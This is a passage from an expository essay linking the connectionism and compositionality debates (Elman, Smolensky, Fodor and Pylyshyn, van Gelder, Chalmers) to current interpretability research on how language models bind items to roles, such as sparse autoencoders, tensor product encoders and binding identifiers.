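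Before averaging, each occurrence of "boy" produced a slightly different hidden state. Most states from the start of a sentence clustered together, as did those from the end, and the states for "girl" varied in much the same way. Elman concluded that the network distinguished a word from its individual occurrences without the indexes or binding operations that symbolic systems use. This doesn't clearly violate the classical condition of constant contribution, because that condition is only approximate and the variation was small and regular. But in a classical system the symbol stays the same and something else records its position, whereas in Elman's network a single vector represents both the word and its position.

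### Following a sentence with principal components

Clustering shows which states are similar, but not how a network moves from one to the next. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. If two hidden units take the values (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8) on three words, all the variation lies along the diagonal, so one number can describe the state for each word. Elman's new network had 70 hidden units, so the method gives 70 directions, and an analyst can plot how the hidden state moves along one or two of them as the network reads a sentence.

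The new network also predicted the next word, but its sentences contained relative clauses. One pair, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", differed only in whether the main subject was singular or plural. To predict the right form of the main verb, the network had to retain that information through the relative clause. Elman found that the paths of the two sentences along the second principal component stayed apart during the relative clause and came together at the main verb, when the network no longer needed the information.

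Relative clauses also had a regular form. Along components 1 and 11, the network's activity followed a characteristic path for a simple sentence, and roughly the same path in a nearby region for a relative clause. A clause inside that clause shifted the pattern again. This is some evidence of reusable structure, since the network processed clauses at different depths in a similar way. The method ranks components by how much the activity varies along them, but a lower-ranked one, such as component 11, may still matter a great deal.

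Elman did not think he had found a language of thought. On the conventional view, a listener retrieves a word from memory and inserts it unchanged into a larger structure, like a brick in a house. In his networks, there is no representation of a word apart from its context, and a word is a cue that moves the network into a new state. Elman compared this to a combination lock. The numbers determine whether the lock opens, and their order matters, but they are not still inside it afterwards. A system like this can respond to how parts are arranged without containing the parts, so it would satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn's condition on processing but not Fodor and McLaughlin's on constituents. (Other connectionists, including Smolensky with his tensor products and Jordan Pollack and David Chalmers with recursive networks, designed vector codes specifically for structured expressions.)

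### Smolensky's subsymbolic thesis

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that such networks represent a concept like "boy" as a pattern of activity over many units, and that individual units stand for finer properties that ordinary words may not name. He argued that the system's exact laws apply to the numerical activity of the units. Symbols and rules describe the resulting behaviour only approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics well for large objects.

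Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the finer properties are still representations, and that subsymbolic theories just "slice them thinner". They also pointed out that classical theorists had long analysed speech sounds, visual objects and word meanings into smaller features, so such features could not be evidence against classical architecture.

They were right about this, but the size of the features was only part of Smolensky's claim. He also held that a symbolic explanation would leave something out, which can be tested by looking for behaviour that the symbolic description predicts incorrectly. Elman's second network may be an example. Its training grammar allowed clauses to be nested without limit, but the network's record of depth degraded after about three levels, which did most harm where the network needed the depth to choose the right verb. The limited precision of the hidden states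 predicts this failure, but the rules of the grammar don't. A classical machine with a small memory would also fail on deep sentences, so the limit alone doesn't refute a symbolic account. The evidence would favour Smolensky if the pattern of errors followed the distances between vectors and had no simple description in terms of rules and memory.

### Does a network store separate beliefs?

In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used small networks to challenge the everyday idea of belief. People normally treat beliefs as separate things, each of which can cause an action without the others. Someone might take an umbrella because she believes it is raining, even though she also believes the umbrella belongs to a neighbour who wants it back. Either belief could have led her to take it, but we assume that only one did.

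Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true or false. They trained a second network on the same 16 and one more. The first network answered correctly, but every judgement drew on the same weights, and no separate part of the network stored the information that dogs have fur. It therefore made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a given answer. The extra proposition had also changed weights throughout the second network, so the two networks shared no obvious internal property that amounted to storing "dogs have fur". They concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs of the kind they think they have.

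The philosopher Andy Clark, among others, replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked at the wrong level. Two networks can have very different weights and still group their inputs in the same way, as NETtalk showed, and an analysis of activation patterns might recover separable states that are not apparent from the weights. This is a good answer to the comparison between the two networks, because a property they share need not be visible in their weights.

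Clusters of activity are a weaker answer to the claim about storage. A pattern of activity lasts only while the network processes an input, but a person goes on believing that dogs have fur while thinking about something else. Whatever the network retains between inputs is in its weights, and a clear cluster of activity does not show that the weights store each fact separately. Hinton's network shows that a network can have separable variables without having separable beliefs. It had separate units for nationality, generation and branch of the family, but it stored facts as general regularities, each of which served many facts at once. Hinton regarded this as an advantage, because a change made for one person also affects what the network will infer about similar people.

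Interpretability researchers mostly look for separable variables, so the search could be worthwhile even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon are right about beliefs. Their argument also doesn't settle whether networks have classical compositional structure, because a network could store all its knowledge in overlapping weights and still build structured representations whenever it processes a sentence.

### Did the networks use the clusters?

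A cluster shows that hidden states differ in an orderly way, but later parts of the network may not use the difference. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained one of Elman's networks on strings from a finite-state grammar, in which the current state determines what can come next. Cluster analysis showed that the hidden layer recorded information about the whole path the string had taken. Elman noted that some of these distinctions were useless for the task, because different paths to the same state permit the same continuations. His own network also distinguished two successive relative clauses at the end of a sentence, although it could have predicted just as well by treating them alike.

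An analyst could have found a clear cluster and given it a sensible name even if it made no difference to the network's behaviour. The evidence that networks used the distinctions found in their hidden units varied between studies. It was fairly good for Hinton's person units, because all information about the person had to pass through them. It was suggestive for Elman's record of grammatical number, which persisted for as long as the task required and then disappeared. It was weaker for NETtalk. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random amounts to every weight and found that changes of up to 0.5 in either direction had little effect. This showed that the network was robust, but changing every weight at random cannot show what one particular distinction does.

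A more selective intervention can test whether Elman's network uses a particular direction to record number. An experimenter could run the network on "boys who boys chase" and replace its value along the second principal component with the value from "boy who boys chase". If the network uses that direction to record number, its prediction should change from "chase" to "chases". If the prediction stays the same, the difference on the graph is real, but the network does not use it to record number. This is activation patching, applied to a direction rather than a whole component, and it is the most important thing present methods add to the early studies. Testing parts by their effects was not entirely new, since Elman's 1991 list of promising techniques included Mozer and Smolensky's skeletonization, which removes the units a network can best do without.

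Automated search also avoids the weakness of choosing categories in advance. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose their 79 categories before they clustered anything, while a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from unlabelled activity and researchers name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder can also find more directions than a layer has units. Principal components are always at right angles, so a layer of 70 units has at most 70 of them. If Elman's network had stored more features than that in superposition, each component would have mixed several together. The most obvious change is scale. Elman could fit his whole vocabulary into one diagram, but the largest dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained are too big for that.

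Interpretability researchers now face versions of the same difficulties. A label for a latent can hide how the latent varies among contexts, as Elman's averages could. A sparse autoencoder will return a dictionary whether or not the network is organised that way, just as clustering always returns a tree. Researchers also still have to ask whether a network represents John in the same way when he hits someone and when he is hit. Elman wrote the grammar that generated his sentences, so he knew which distinctions the network needed and could recognise the ones it didn't. Researchers studying language models lack this advantage, because nobody has a complete grammar of the text used to train them.

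## Does a sum of feature directions contain its parts as a sentence contains its words?

If the linear representation hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions. The terms of a sum look like parts, but it isn't obvious that the sum contains them, as it would have to for the network to meet the classical condition that the parts occur whenever the whole does. A printed sentence contains its words, which can be cut out of the page. The number 7 equals 3 + 4, but it also equals 2 + 5, and none of these numbers can be found inside it.

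### Adding a dog and a cat

Suppose that a layer has two units, and that it represents a dog by the vector (1, 0) and a cat by (0, 1). If features simply add, its state for "dog chases cat" is

(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

The state for "cat chases dog" is (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1), the same as for "dog chases cat". (The example omits a vector for "chases" because it would add the same amount to both.) The layer represents both animals but not which one does the chasing. If later layers receive only this vector, they cannot recover that information, because the same input always produces the same output. A transformer has a separate vector for each position in the text, so it can store the information elsewhere, but the problem remains wherever one vector has to represent a whole event.

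In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism applies to networks in which each concept has its own fixed units. Such a network can combine concepts only by switching on the units for each, which produces an unstructured sum. He also points out that their argument proves too much, because it would deny compositional structure even to networks that implement a classical machine, which everyone agreed could have it. In his view, these networks escape the criticism because a concept can appear in different places in them, as a symbol can on a tape. Other networks could do the same if the pattern for a concept changed with its place in the sentence.

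The vector (1, 1) seems to contain its parts only because the dog and cat directions each line up with a unit, and both units are on. If both directions are rotated by the same angle, dog might become (0.6, 0.8) and cat (−0.8, 0.6). Their sum is then (−0.2, 1.4), which contains neither direction's numbers. The network can still recover the dog feature by taking the dot product with the dog direction, which is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1. The residual stream of a transformer has no special axes, so its features are more likely to resemble the rotated pair.

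### Two kinds of compositionality

The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave names to this difference in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989). He calls a way of combining parts concatenative if every whole literally contains an occurrence of each part, as the formula "(P&Q)" contains a "P" and a "Q". He calls it functionally compositional if there are general and reliable procedures for building wholes out of parts and for getting the parts back, even if the wholes don't contain the parts.

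Van Gelder illustrates functional compositionality with the logician Kurt Gödel's code, which assigns a number to every logical formula. If the symbol for "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5, the number for "not P" is 2³ × 3⁵, or 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers the 3 and the 5, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation. But the numeral "1944" doesn't contain a "5". Van Gelder sums up the connectionist position as "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

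In general, a sum of feature directions is at best functionally compositional, meaning that a procedure can recover the parts from the sum, and only while few features are active at once. When more are active, the directions can cancel out, as three arrows of equal length spaced evenly in a plane do, and then no procedure can recover them.

Recovery also matters for Olah's distinction between composition and superposition, because retrieving features from superposition requires a nonlinear operation. In one code that mixes the two, neurons A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square. Each neuron also helps to represent other colours or shapes, so no single neuron stands for green, but a later layer can still compute that the square is green.

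Decoding a property from a network does not show that the property is one of the network's parts. Olah's local code has one neuron for every combination of colour and shape. In a network that uses this code, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to detect a property, could detect red by adding up the neurons for all the red shapes. Olah doubts that this network has a red feature. Van Gelder's definition supports his doubt, because it requires procedures both for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts from the whole, and this network has no procedure that builds a red circle out of red.

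### Turning actives into passives

Jordan Pollack designed a network that learns a functionally compositional code. His recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, takes three vectors side by side, such as those for "John", "loves" and "Michael", and passes them through a much smaller hidden layer. Training adjusts the weights until the output reproduces all three inputs. The hidden layer must then hold enough information to rebuild the sentence, so its pattern of activity can serve as a compressed code for the whole. This code is the same length as the code for one word, so it can go back into the network as one of the three inputs to a larger structure. Van Gelder reports that careful analysis of Pollack's patterns found nothing that could count as an occurrence of the original elements.

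A classical theorist might grant all this but object that if a network had to unpack a sentence into words before doing anything with it, the compressed code would just be a way of storing symbols. Chalmers accepted that such a network would in effect implement a classical machine, so he tested whether a network could work on the compressed code directly.

Chalmers used five names as subjects, five verbs and five names as objects. These gave 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passives, such as "Michael is loved by John". Each word occupied 13 units. A RAAM with 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units learned to encode and decode all 250 sentences. He then trained a second network, with three layers of 13 units, to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive. He trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences.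 When the RAAM decoded the results, all 50 were correct, and a network trained to turn passives into actives did equally well.

If the second network had only memorised its 75 pairs, it should have failed on the new ones. So the experiment is good evidence that a process can respond to the arrangement of parts without a separate step that extracts them. It is weaker evidence that any item can fill any role, because the RAAM had already learned to encode the test sentences, and every sentence had one of two simple forms. Chalmers did not teach the networks a new name and test whether they could use it in every position, as Gareth Evans's test would require. He also acknowledged that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. The design doesn't completely rule out unpacking either. Training could have made the 13 hidden units in the second network's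 middle layer separate the words, and only an analysis of those units would settle whether it did.

### Binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky solved this by designing the code rather than leaving it to training. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) describes the tensor product representation, in which items are called fillers, the places they occupy are called roles, and each filler and role has its own vector. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other, so two vectors with two entries each give a grid of four numbers.

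Let agent, the role of the chaser, be (1, 0), and patient, the role of the one chased, be (0, 1). The rows of each grid below correspond to the entries of the animal's vector, and the columns to the entries of the role's vector. "Dog chases cat" is dog ⊗ agent + cat ⊗ patient:

```
1 0     0 0     1 0
0 0  +  0 1  =  0 1
```

"Cat chases dog" is cat ⊗ agent + dog ⊗ patient:

```
0 0     0 1     0 1
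1 0  +  0 0  =  1 0
```

The two sentences now have different representations. Multiplying a sentence's grid by the agent vector shows who is chasing. For the first grid, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the dog. Multiplying by the patient vector gives (0, 1), the cat. For the second grid, the same two operations give the cat as agent and the dog as patient. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, notes that the network can also do the reverse, taking an item's vector and returning its role.

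The answers are exact here because the role vectors are at right angles and have length one. If patient were (0.6, 0.8) instead, asking for the agent of "dog chases cat" would give (1, 0.6), which is the dog vector plus 0.6 times the cat vector. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead of the agent vector would give the dog vector alone, because (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the new patient vector and has a dot product of 1 with agent. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky showed that a network can extract every component exactly if the structure is within its capacity, and that accuracy declines gradually beyond that point.

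Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about sets of role-labelled items also applies to a single layer of tensor products. The representation of "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" includes John ⊗ agent + Bill ⊗ agent, which equals (John + Bill) ⊗ agent and doesn't record which man goes with which verb. Smolensky's remedy is to treat the representation of a whole clause as a filler and bind it to a further role, such as "first clause" or "second clause". This keeps the clauses apart but makes the representation larger. A clause that took four numbers now takes eight, and each further level of nesting multiplies the size again.

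A tensor product representation is still a sum of directions. Written in a line, the two grids are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), where "dog as agent" is the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and "dog as patient" is (0, 1, 0, 0). A researcher who found all four such directions would have a complete dictionary for this layer, with a clear meaning for each entry, but nothing in it would show that two of the entries concern the same dog. The two dog directions are at right angles, so they are no more alike than "dog as agent" and "cat as patient". They share a factor in a multiplication, which a method that looks only for terms in a sum will not find.

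This is a reason to doubt that the code meets the classical condition of constant contribution. In *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, Martin and Doumas (2019) go further and argue that a brain that bound items by multiplication could not achieve the compositionality of human thought and language. In the example, however, unbinding gives the same vector, (1, 0), whether the dog is agent or patient. The item is therefore constant for any process that retrieves it by unbinding, though not for one that reads the combined directions. McCoy (2025) hypothesizes that trained networks use tensor products implicitly, even when nobody designed them to.

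### Can a part have effects if it isn't there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin rejected Smolensky's solution. As Aydede explains, their main worry was whether the parts of a representation could have effects. In a classical machine, "A" is physically present in "A&B", so a process can respond to it. When a network is in the state for "dog chases cat", the vectors for dog and agent need not occur anywhere. Fodor and McLaughlin inferred that these vectors cannot affect what happens next, and that no process can be sensitive to a structure made of them. In their view, Smolensky had shown how a vector could represent constituent structure without showing how the vector itself could have constituent structure.

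Smolensky later compared the components to the notes of a chord, whose sound waves add up to one complicated wave in which a listener can still pick out individual notes. Fodor and McLaughlin's general answer to such comparisons is that a cause that would have been present only in other circumstances cannot have actual effects. The comparison is also imperfect because a chord's strings each send out waves that meet in the air, while a network can reach the state (1, 0, 0, 1) without ever producing dog ⊗ agent by itself.

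Smolensky's second defence doesn't need the components to be causes in the same way as classical symbols. It relies on his view that a network's exact laws apply to the activity of its units, which Guarini describes as a split between levels. If that is right, we shouldn't expect the exact causal explanation to refer to a dog.

The simplest way to assess Fodor and McLaughlin's inference is to look at what a layer does with a sum. Much of a network's computation is linear, and a linear operation W has the property that

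W(x + y) = Wx + Wy

Under a linear operation, dog ⊗ agent has the same effect on the result whether or not cat ⊗ patient is also present. One linear operation swaps the columns of the grid, which turns "dog chases cat" into "cat chases dog". It would do the same for any other pair of animals, even one the network had never represented before. The operation depends on which item is in which role, but it never produces the vector for dog or cat alone. This is a simpler version of Chalmers's experiment that can be checked by hand.

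A nonlinear operation's response to a sum need not equal the sum of its responses to the parts. Suppose a unit adds the activity of the dog and cat units, subtracts 1, and cuts off negative results with a ReLU. Its output is 0 for a dog alone, 0 for a cat alone and 1 for both, so the dog's contribution depends on whether there is a cat. This doesn't rule out treating the dog as a part, because classical rules often work this way too. For example, a rule that applies to expressions of the form "P and Q" doesn't apply to P alone.

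An experimenter can also change one component and leave the rest. Subtracting dog ⊗ agent from the state for "dog chases cat" and adding cat ⊗ agent changes the agent decoded from it from dog to cat. Activation patching along a direction applies the same test to a trained network. If the output changes as predicted, the network's behaviour depends on the activation's position along that direction. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that this compares two whole vectors without showing that either contains a smaller object with its own effects. The objection has some merit, because adding almost any large vector will change what a network does, even if the vector means nothing.

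Their inference nonetheless seems wrong. In the grid, one unit is active exactly when the dog is the agent, so "dog as agent" is physically present even in a strict sense. If we rotate the space and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it to match, the combination no longer has its own unit, but the network responds to every input exactly as before. If sensitivity to structure required each part to be physically separate, the rotation should have destroyed that sensitivity. (The argument applies to spaces like the residual stream, which other layers read by linear operations. Rotating a set of neurons just before a ReLU would usually change the output.) Fodor and McLaughlin can stipulate that a constituent must be physically present, but they cannot justify the stipulation by claiming that nothing else could explain structure-sensitive processing.

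They also argued that minds are systematic as a matter of law, so it isn't enough to show that a network could be systematic. This objection is harder to dismiss for trained networks. Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" if and only if it can represent "b loves a", but he could just as easily wire it to link "a loves b" to some unrelated thought instead. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that what matters is whether normal development reliably produces the right wiring. Guarini replied that the objection should address the tensor product architecture rather than networks in general. The architecture's rules of multiplication and addition apply to every filler and every role, so if it can represent Jack loving Jill, it can represent Jill loving Jack.

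Guarini's reply works for a network built to multiply fillers by roles. Nobody builds a general binding operation like this into an ordinary language model. Training might produce one, but it might instead produce separate directions for "dog as agent", "dog as patient" and "cat as agent", and none for "cat as patient". Each direction would be a valid feature, but the network would have the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said native speakers never have.

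### Too many ways to divide a vector

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also of (2, 3) and (−1, −2), and of infinitely many other pairs. Guarini answered that a string of letters has the same problem. "Jack loves Jill" could divide into "Ja", "cklovesJ" and "ill". A classical machine rules this out because it has mechanisms for recognising words, and a tensor product network likewise has mechanisms for recognising fillers and roles.

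This is a good answer on Smolensky's behalf, since he chose the vectors and knows what they are. A researcher who opens up a trained network doesn't have that advantage. The two sentences about the dog and the cat, for example, also divide like this:

```
1 0     ½ ½      ½ −½
0 1  =  ½ ½  +  −½  ½

0 1     ½ ½      ½ −½
1 0  =  ½ ½  −  −½  ½
```

The grid of four positive halves is common to both sentences, so it could mean that a dog and a cat are involved in a chase. The other grid is added for one sentence and subtracted for the other, so it could mean which animal is chasing which. On this description, the network has two features, and no item fills a role. This description fits both states exactly as well as Smolensky's, and linear operations do not distinguish between the two ways of dividing the states.

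Examining more sentences would help researchers decide between the two descriptions. With ten animals, the role-filler description needs ten item vectors and two role vectors. The rival description needs two grids for every pair of animals, ninety in total, if it treats each pair separately. Researchers can also use the role-filler description to predict the state for a pair they haven't yet examined, then check the prediction.

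Sparse autoencoders use sparsity to choose among decompositions, and under certain conditions only one decomposition is sparse enough. Suppose the dictionary of directions is known and a vector is a sum of *k* of them. If every set of 2*k* directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then no other sum of *k* or fewer directions equals that vector. Subtracting one such sum from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* directions that equals zero, which is impossible if they are linearly independent.

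In a plane, this guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. If the dictionary with dog and cat also has a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), for horse, then the vector (1, 1) is either dog plus cat or about 1.41 times horse. The second answer has fewer terms and less total activity, so a method that prefers sparse answers will report a horse even if the network was representing a dog and a cat. In a layer with 100 units, if every set of 100 feature directions is linearly independent, the guarantee covers up to 50 active features, though noise and the limits of practical algorithms reduce that number. Olah, who draws on the same branch of mathematics, notes that if only a fixed number of features can be active together, the number a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

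The guarantee assumes a known dictionary, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary, and separate training runs may learn different ones. The guarantee also applies only to terms in a sum. For the chase, the correct sparse answer would be "dog as agent" and "cat as patient", and someone would still have to discover that each term is a product.

### A language of thought without classical parts

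Measured against the four conditions, a plain sum of features does poorly, and a tensor product does much better.

| Condition | Plain sum of features | Sum of tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| A part makes the same contribution everywhere | Yes for the vector it adds, though not necessarily for its meaning | Yes after unbinding, but the combined direction changes with the role |
| The parts occur whenever the whole does | Not in general, though later layers can recover them if few are active | Not in general, though later layers can recover them within the code's capacity |
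| Processing responds to arrangement | No, because the sum doesn't record it | It can, as when an operation swaps the roles |
| Any item can fill any role | No, because there are no roles | Yes, if the network has a general binding operation |

Philosophers disagree about whether a system has a language of thought if its representations meet the conditions on arrangement and roles but don't contain their parts. Guarini agrees with van Gelder that it does not. Aydede says that it does, and compares a language of thought to a system of logic, which many notations can express. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* also takes the classical side, arguing that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers, even though their original argument for it fails.

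In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defends an intermediate position for human brains. He calls a language of thought classical if its representations and computations are digital, as in an ordinary computer, and nonclassical otherwise. He argues that what we know about neurons rules out the classical kind and favours a nonclassical one, in which some neural representations mirror part of the structure of natural language but the brain encodes and processes them nondigitally. He limits this claim to human thinking that supports and depends on natural language.

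Piccinini draws a different distinction from van Gelder, who asks whether the whole contains its parts. A system could have discrete symbols and combine them without preserving them, as Gödel's code does, or have continuous vectors and store them side by side. Piccinini's argument from neural hardware doesn't apply to language models, which run on digital chips, but his minimum standard for a language-like representation does. It requires constituents that play the roles of subjects and predicates, combine into something equivalent to a simple sentence, and can then form complex ones. The vector (1, 1) doesn't meet this standard because it represents a dog and a cat but nothing that either of them does. The tensor products meet it once they include a vector for the verb. So a network whose activation vectors are sums could still have a nonclassical language of thought, but researchers would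 need evidence that it binds items to roles, which a list of its features would not provide.

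## How do language models record which thing plays which role?

Adding the vectors for a dog and a cat does not record which is chasing the other, and neither does a list of active features. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argue in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that the search for features is therefore incomplete without an account of how networks combine them. Language models can answer questions about who is chasing whom, so they must record such relations somewhere. How they do so is our best evidence on whether trained networks contain anything like classical structure.

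### How binding can mislead a search for features

One binding scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas describe would be easy for a transformer to learn. To represent the ordered pair x and y, the network passes y through a fixed matrix A before adding it to x:

r = x + Ay

An attention head does something similar, since it multiplies whatever it copies from one position by a matrix before adding it at another. Suppose that a layer has four units, dog is (1, 0, 0, 0), cat is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the matrix A moves the first two numbers into the last two places. If we leave the chaser's vector unchanged and multiply the other animal's vector by A, then "dog chases cat" is (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1), while "cat chases dog" is (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0).

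A sparse autoencoder trained on many such vectors would probably find one direction for a dog that chases and another for a dog that runs away. With *m* concepts, it would find 2*m* directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features and count them as false positives, because a reader of the dictionary will mistake one concept in two places for two concepts.

Echo features might also explain why the best direction for predicting a network's behaviour sometimes works poorly for changing it. For example, a layer might add information about the previous word to the current word's vector. A researcher who looks for toxic content at the last word of each prompt, which is usually harmless, will then find the direction that means "the previous word was toxic". Subtracting that direction may do little to prevent toxic text if the next word depends mainly on the separate direction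 that means "the current word is toxic".

Binding can also hide features. If a network multiplies concepts together, *m* concepts give up to *m*² combinations, and many will be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to learn. It might learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture". Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as conjecture about idealised networks. They propose checking whether a single matrix turns many dictionary entries into their apparent duplicates, which would be strong evidence that the duplicates came from binding.

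### Fitting a tensor product to a trained network

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for Smolensky's tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to use them. Their tool is the tensor product encoder, a small model that learns to imitate the activations of a frozen network. The researcher describes each input as a set of items and roles. The encoder learns a vector for every item and every role, multiplies them in pairs, adds up the products, and maps the total to the network's activation space with a learned matrix W and offset b:

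h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Zhang and McCoy began with three types of small recurrent network that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. One half of each network reads the sequence into a hidden state, and the other half produces the output from it. When they replaced the hidden state with the encoder's imitation of it, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time on average.

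They then turned to sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. For embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, the encoder accounted for 90% to 94% of the variation in the activations (an R² of 0.90 to 0.94). For three language models, they imitated the vector at the final full stop, and the encoder accounted for only 64% to 74% of the variation, even though the sentences differ in only three words. They suggest that the fit is worse because training never required that vector to represent the whole sentence.

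Zhang and McCoy also derived four common interpretability methods from the same equation:

- **Analogies.** If two sequences differ only in that the second number is 5 instead of 1, everything else cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference is W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂), whatever the other numbers are, so adding it to another sequence with 1 in second place should turn that 1 into a 5.
- **Linear probes.** A probe for the subject of a sentence undoes W, unbinds the subject role, and compares the result with the vector for each word.
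- **Sparse autoencoders.** One latent for each pairing of a word and a role can detect that pairing by the same operations.
- **Activation patching.** Replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject should change the activation by W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject).

The methods they built this way performed about as well as the usual versions. In the patching experiment, the language model read "the actor will see the student" and had to complete "the student will be seen by the". Zhang and McCoy calculated the change in activation from the encoder instead of measuring it in a second run. Across layers and positions, the correlation between the effects of this method and those of ordinary patching was above 0.999 in all three language models. The constructed probes also had similar weaknesses to ordinary ones. In one network that reversed sequences, an ordinary probe identified the first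 number only 59% of the time and the constructed one 57%, although the network always reversed the sequence correctly.

A good fit is weaker evidence for tensor products than it seems. The sentences contained only 82 different nouns and verbs, and Zhang and McCoy gave each one a vector of at least 128 numbers. Vectors that long allow the products of words and roles to all be linearly independent, and W can then map each product to any direction. The encoder could therefore fit a network in which "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" had nothing in common, as long as the contributions of the subject, verb and object add up. The four derivations work for any code that adds in this way, because each reads or changes one role at a time. In all six models, a supervised sparse autoencoder with 159 separate latents, one for each pairing of word and role, reconstructed the activations slightly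 better than the one derived from tensor products.

Zhang and McCoy found better evidence by training new encoders on sentences in which seven nouns never appeared as the subject and seven others never appeared as the object, then testing them on sentences with the missing pairings. If the representations of "professor" as subject and as object were unrelated, an encoder trained on sentences with "professor" only as the object could not have learned what to add when it was the subject. Yet the average R² for the embedding models fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. In a similar test with number sequences, the imitated states produced the right output 94% of the time on average, though only 82% for one of the copying networks. So these networks seem to reuse something about an item when its role changes, as the tensor product hypothesis predicts. We would not expect this if they used a list of unrelated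 features.

The sentence version of this test did not include the three language models. The missing pairings were new only to the encoder, so the test shows that the networks' representations are regular, but not whether the networks can handle a noun in an unfamiliar role. Because the sentences followed a fixed template, the subject was always the second word, and the role that Zhang and McCoy labelled "subject" might equally have been "second word". They chose the roles by hand, and the sentences had no nested clauses, which a tensor product needs a further level of binding to represent.

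### Labels that show what belongs together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a binding method that uses the separate vectors a transformer keeps for each position in the text. Their main task tells a model that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asks which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model labels the two members of each pair with a matching identifier, and represents it by a vector that it adds to theirs:

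- Alice + identifier 1, France + identifier 1
- Bob + identifier 2, Thailand + identifier 2

To answer the question, the model finds the country whose identifier matches Bob's. (Strictly, each identifier is a pair of vectors, one for people and one for countries.)

Feng and Steinhardt could estimate the difference between two identifiers, though they could not observe either one alone. They averaged the activations for the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average for the first, which cancelled out whatever was specific to particular countries. If the hypothesis is right, adding this difference to France's activation and subtracting it from Thailand's should swap their identifiers, and the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, this reduced accuracy on the original pairing from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the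 people's identifiers instead had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The identifiers also seem fairly general. With three pairs in the text, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers with ones from another task. Accuracy was 80% with identifiers from sentences about who likes which fruit and 71% with identifiers from sentences about coloured shapes. The original task's own identifiers gave 88%, and chance was 33%. In a multiple-choice task, however, a related model did not use identifiers and instead combined each answer directly with its letter at one position.

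This is binding by addition, and it works only because the model stores each pair in a different place. If the model added everything into one vector, (France + identifier 1) + (Thailand + identifier 2) would equal (France + identifier 2) + (Thailand + identifier 1), and the pairing would be lost. In one respect this arrangement resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape more than a tensor product does, since the items sit side by side and each makes the same contribution whatever its identifier. But a dictionary of features could easily miss the arrangement because, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out, an identifier only has to differ from the others in the same text and need not stand for anything in the input or output.

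The experiments leave open whether any item can fill any role. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out that the subject and object in the sentences cannot change places. For example, a person can live in France, but not the reverse. The model therefore never had to distinguish two arrangements of the same items, which is the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about.

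### Several mechanisms at once

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used texts with two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to twenty groups of items and found that language models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. Suppose the text is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question is who loves pie.

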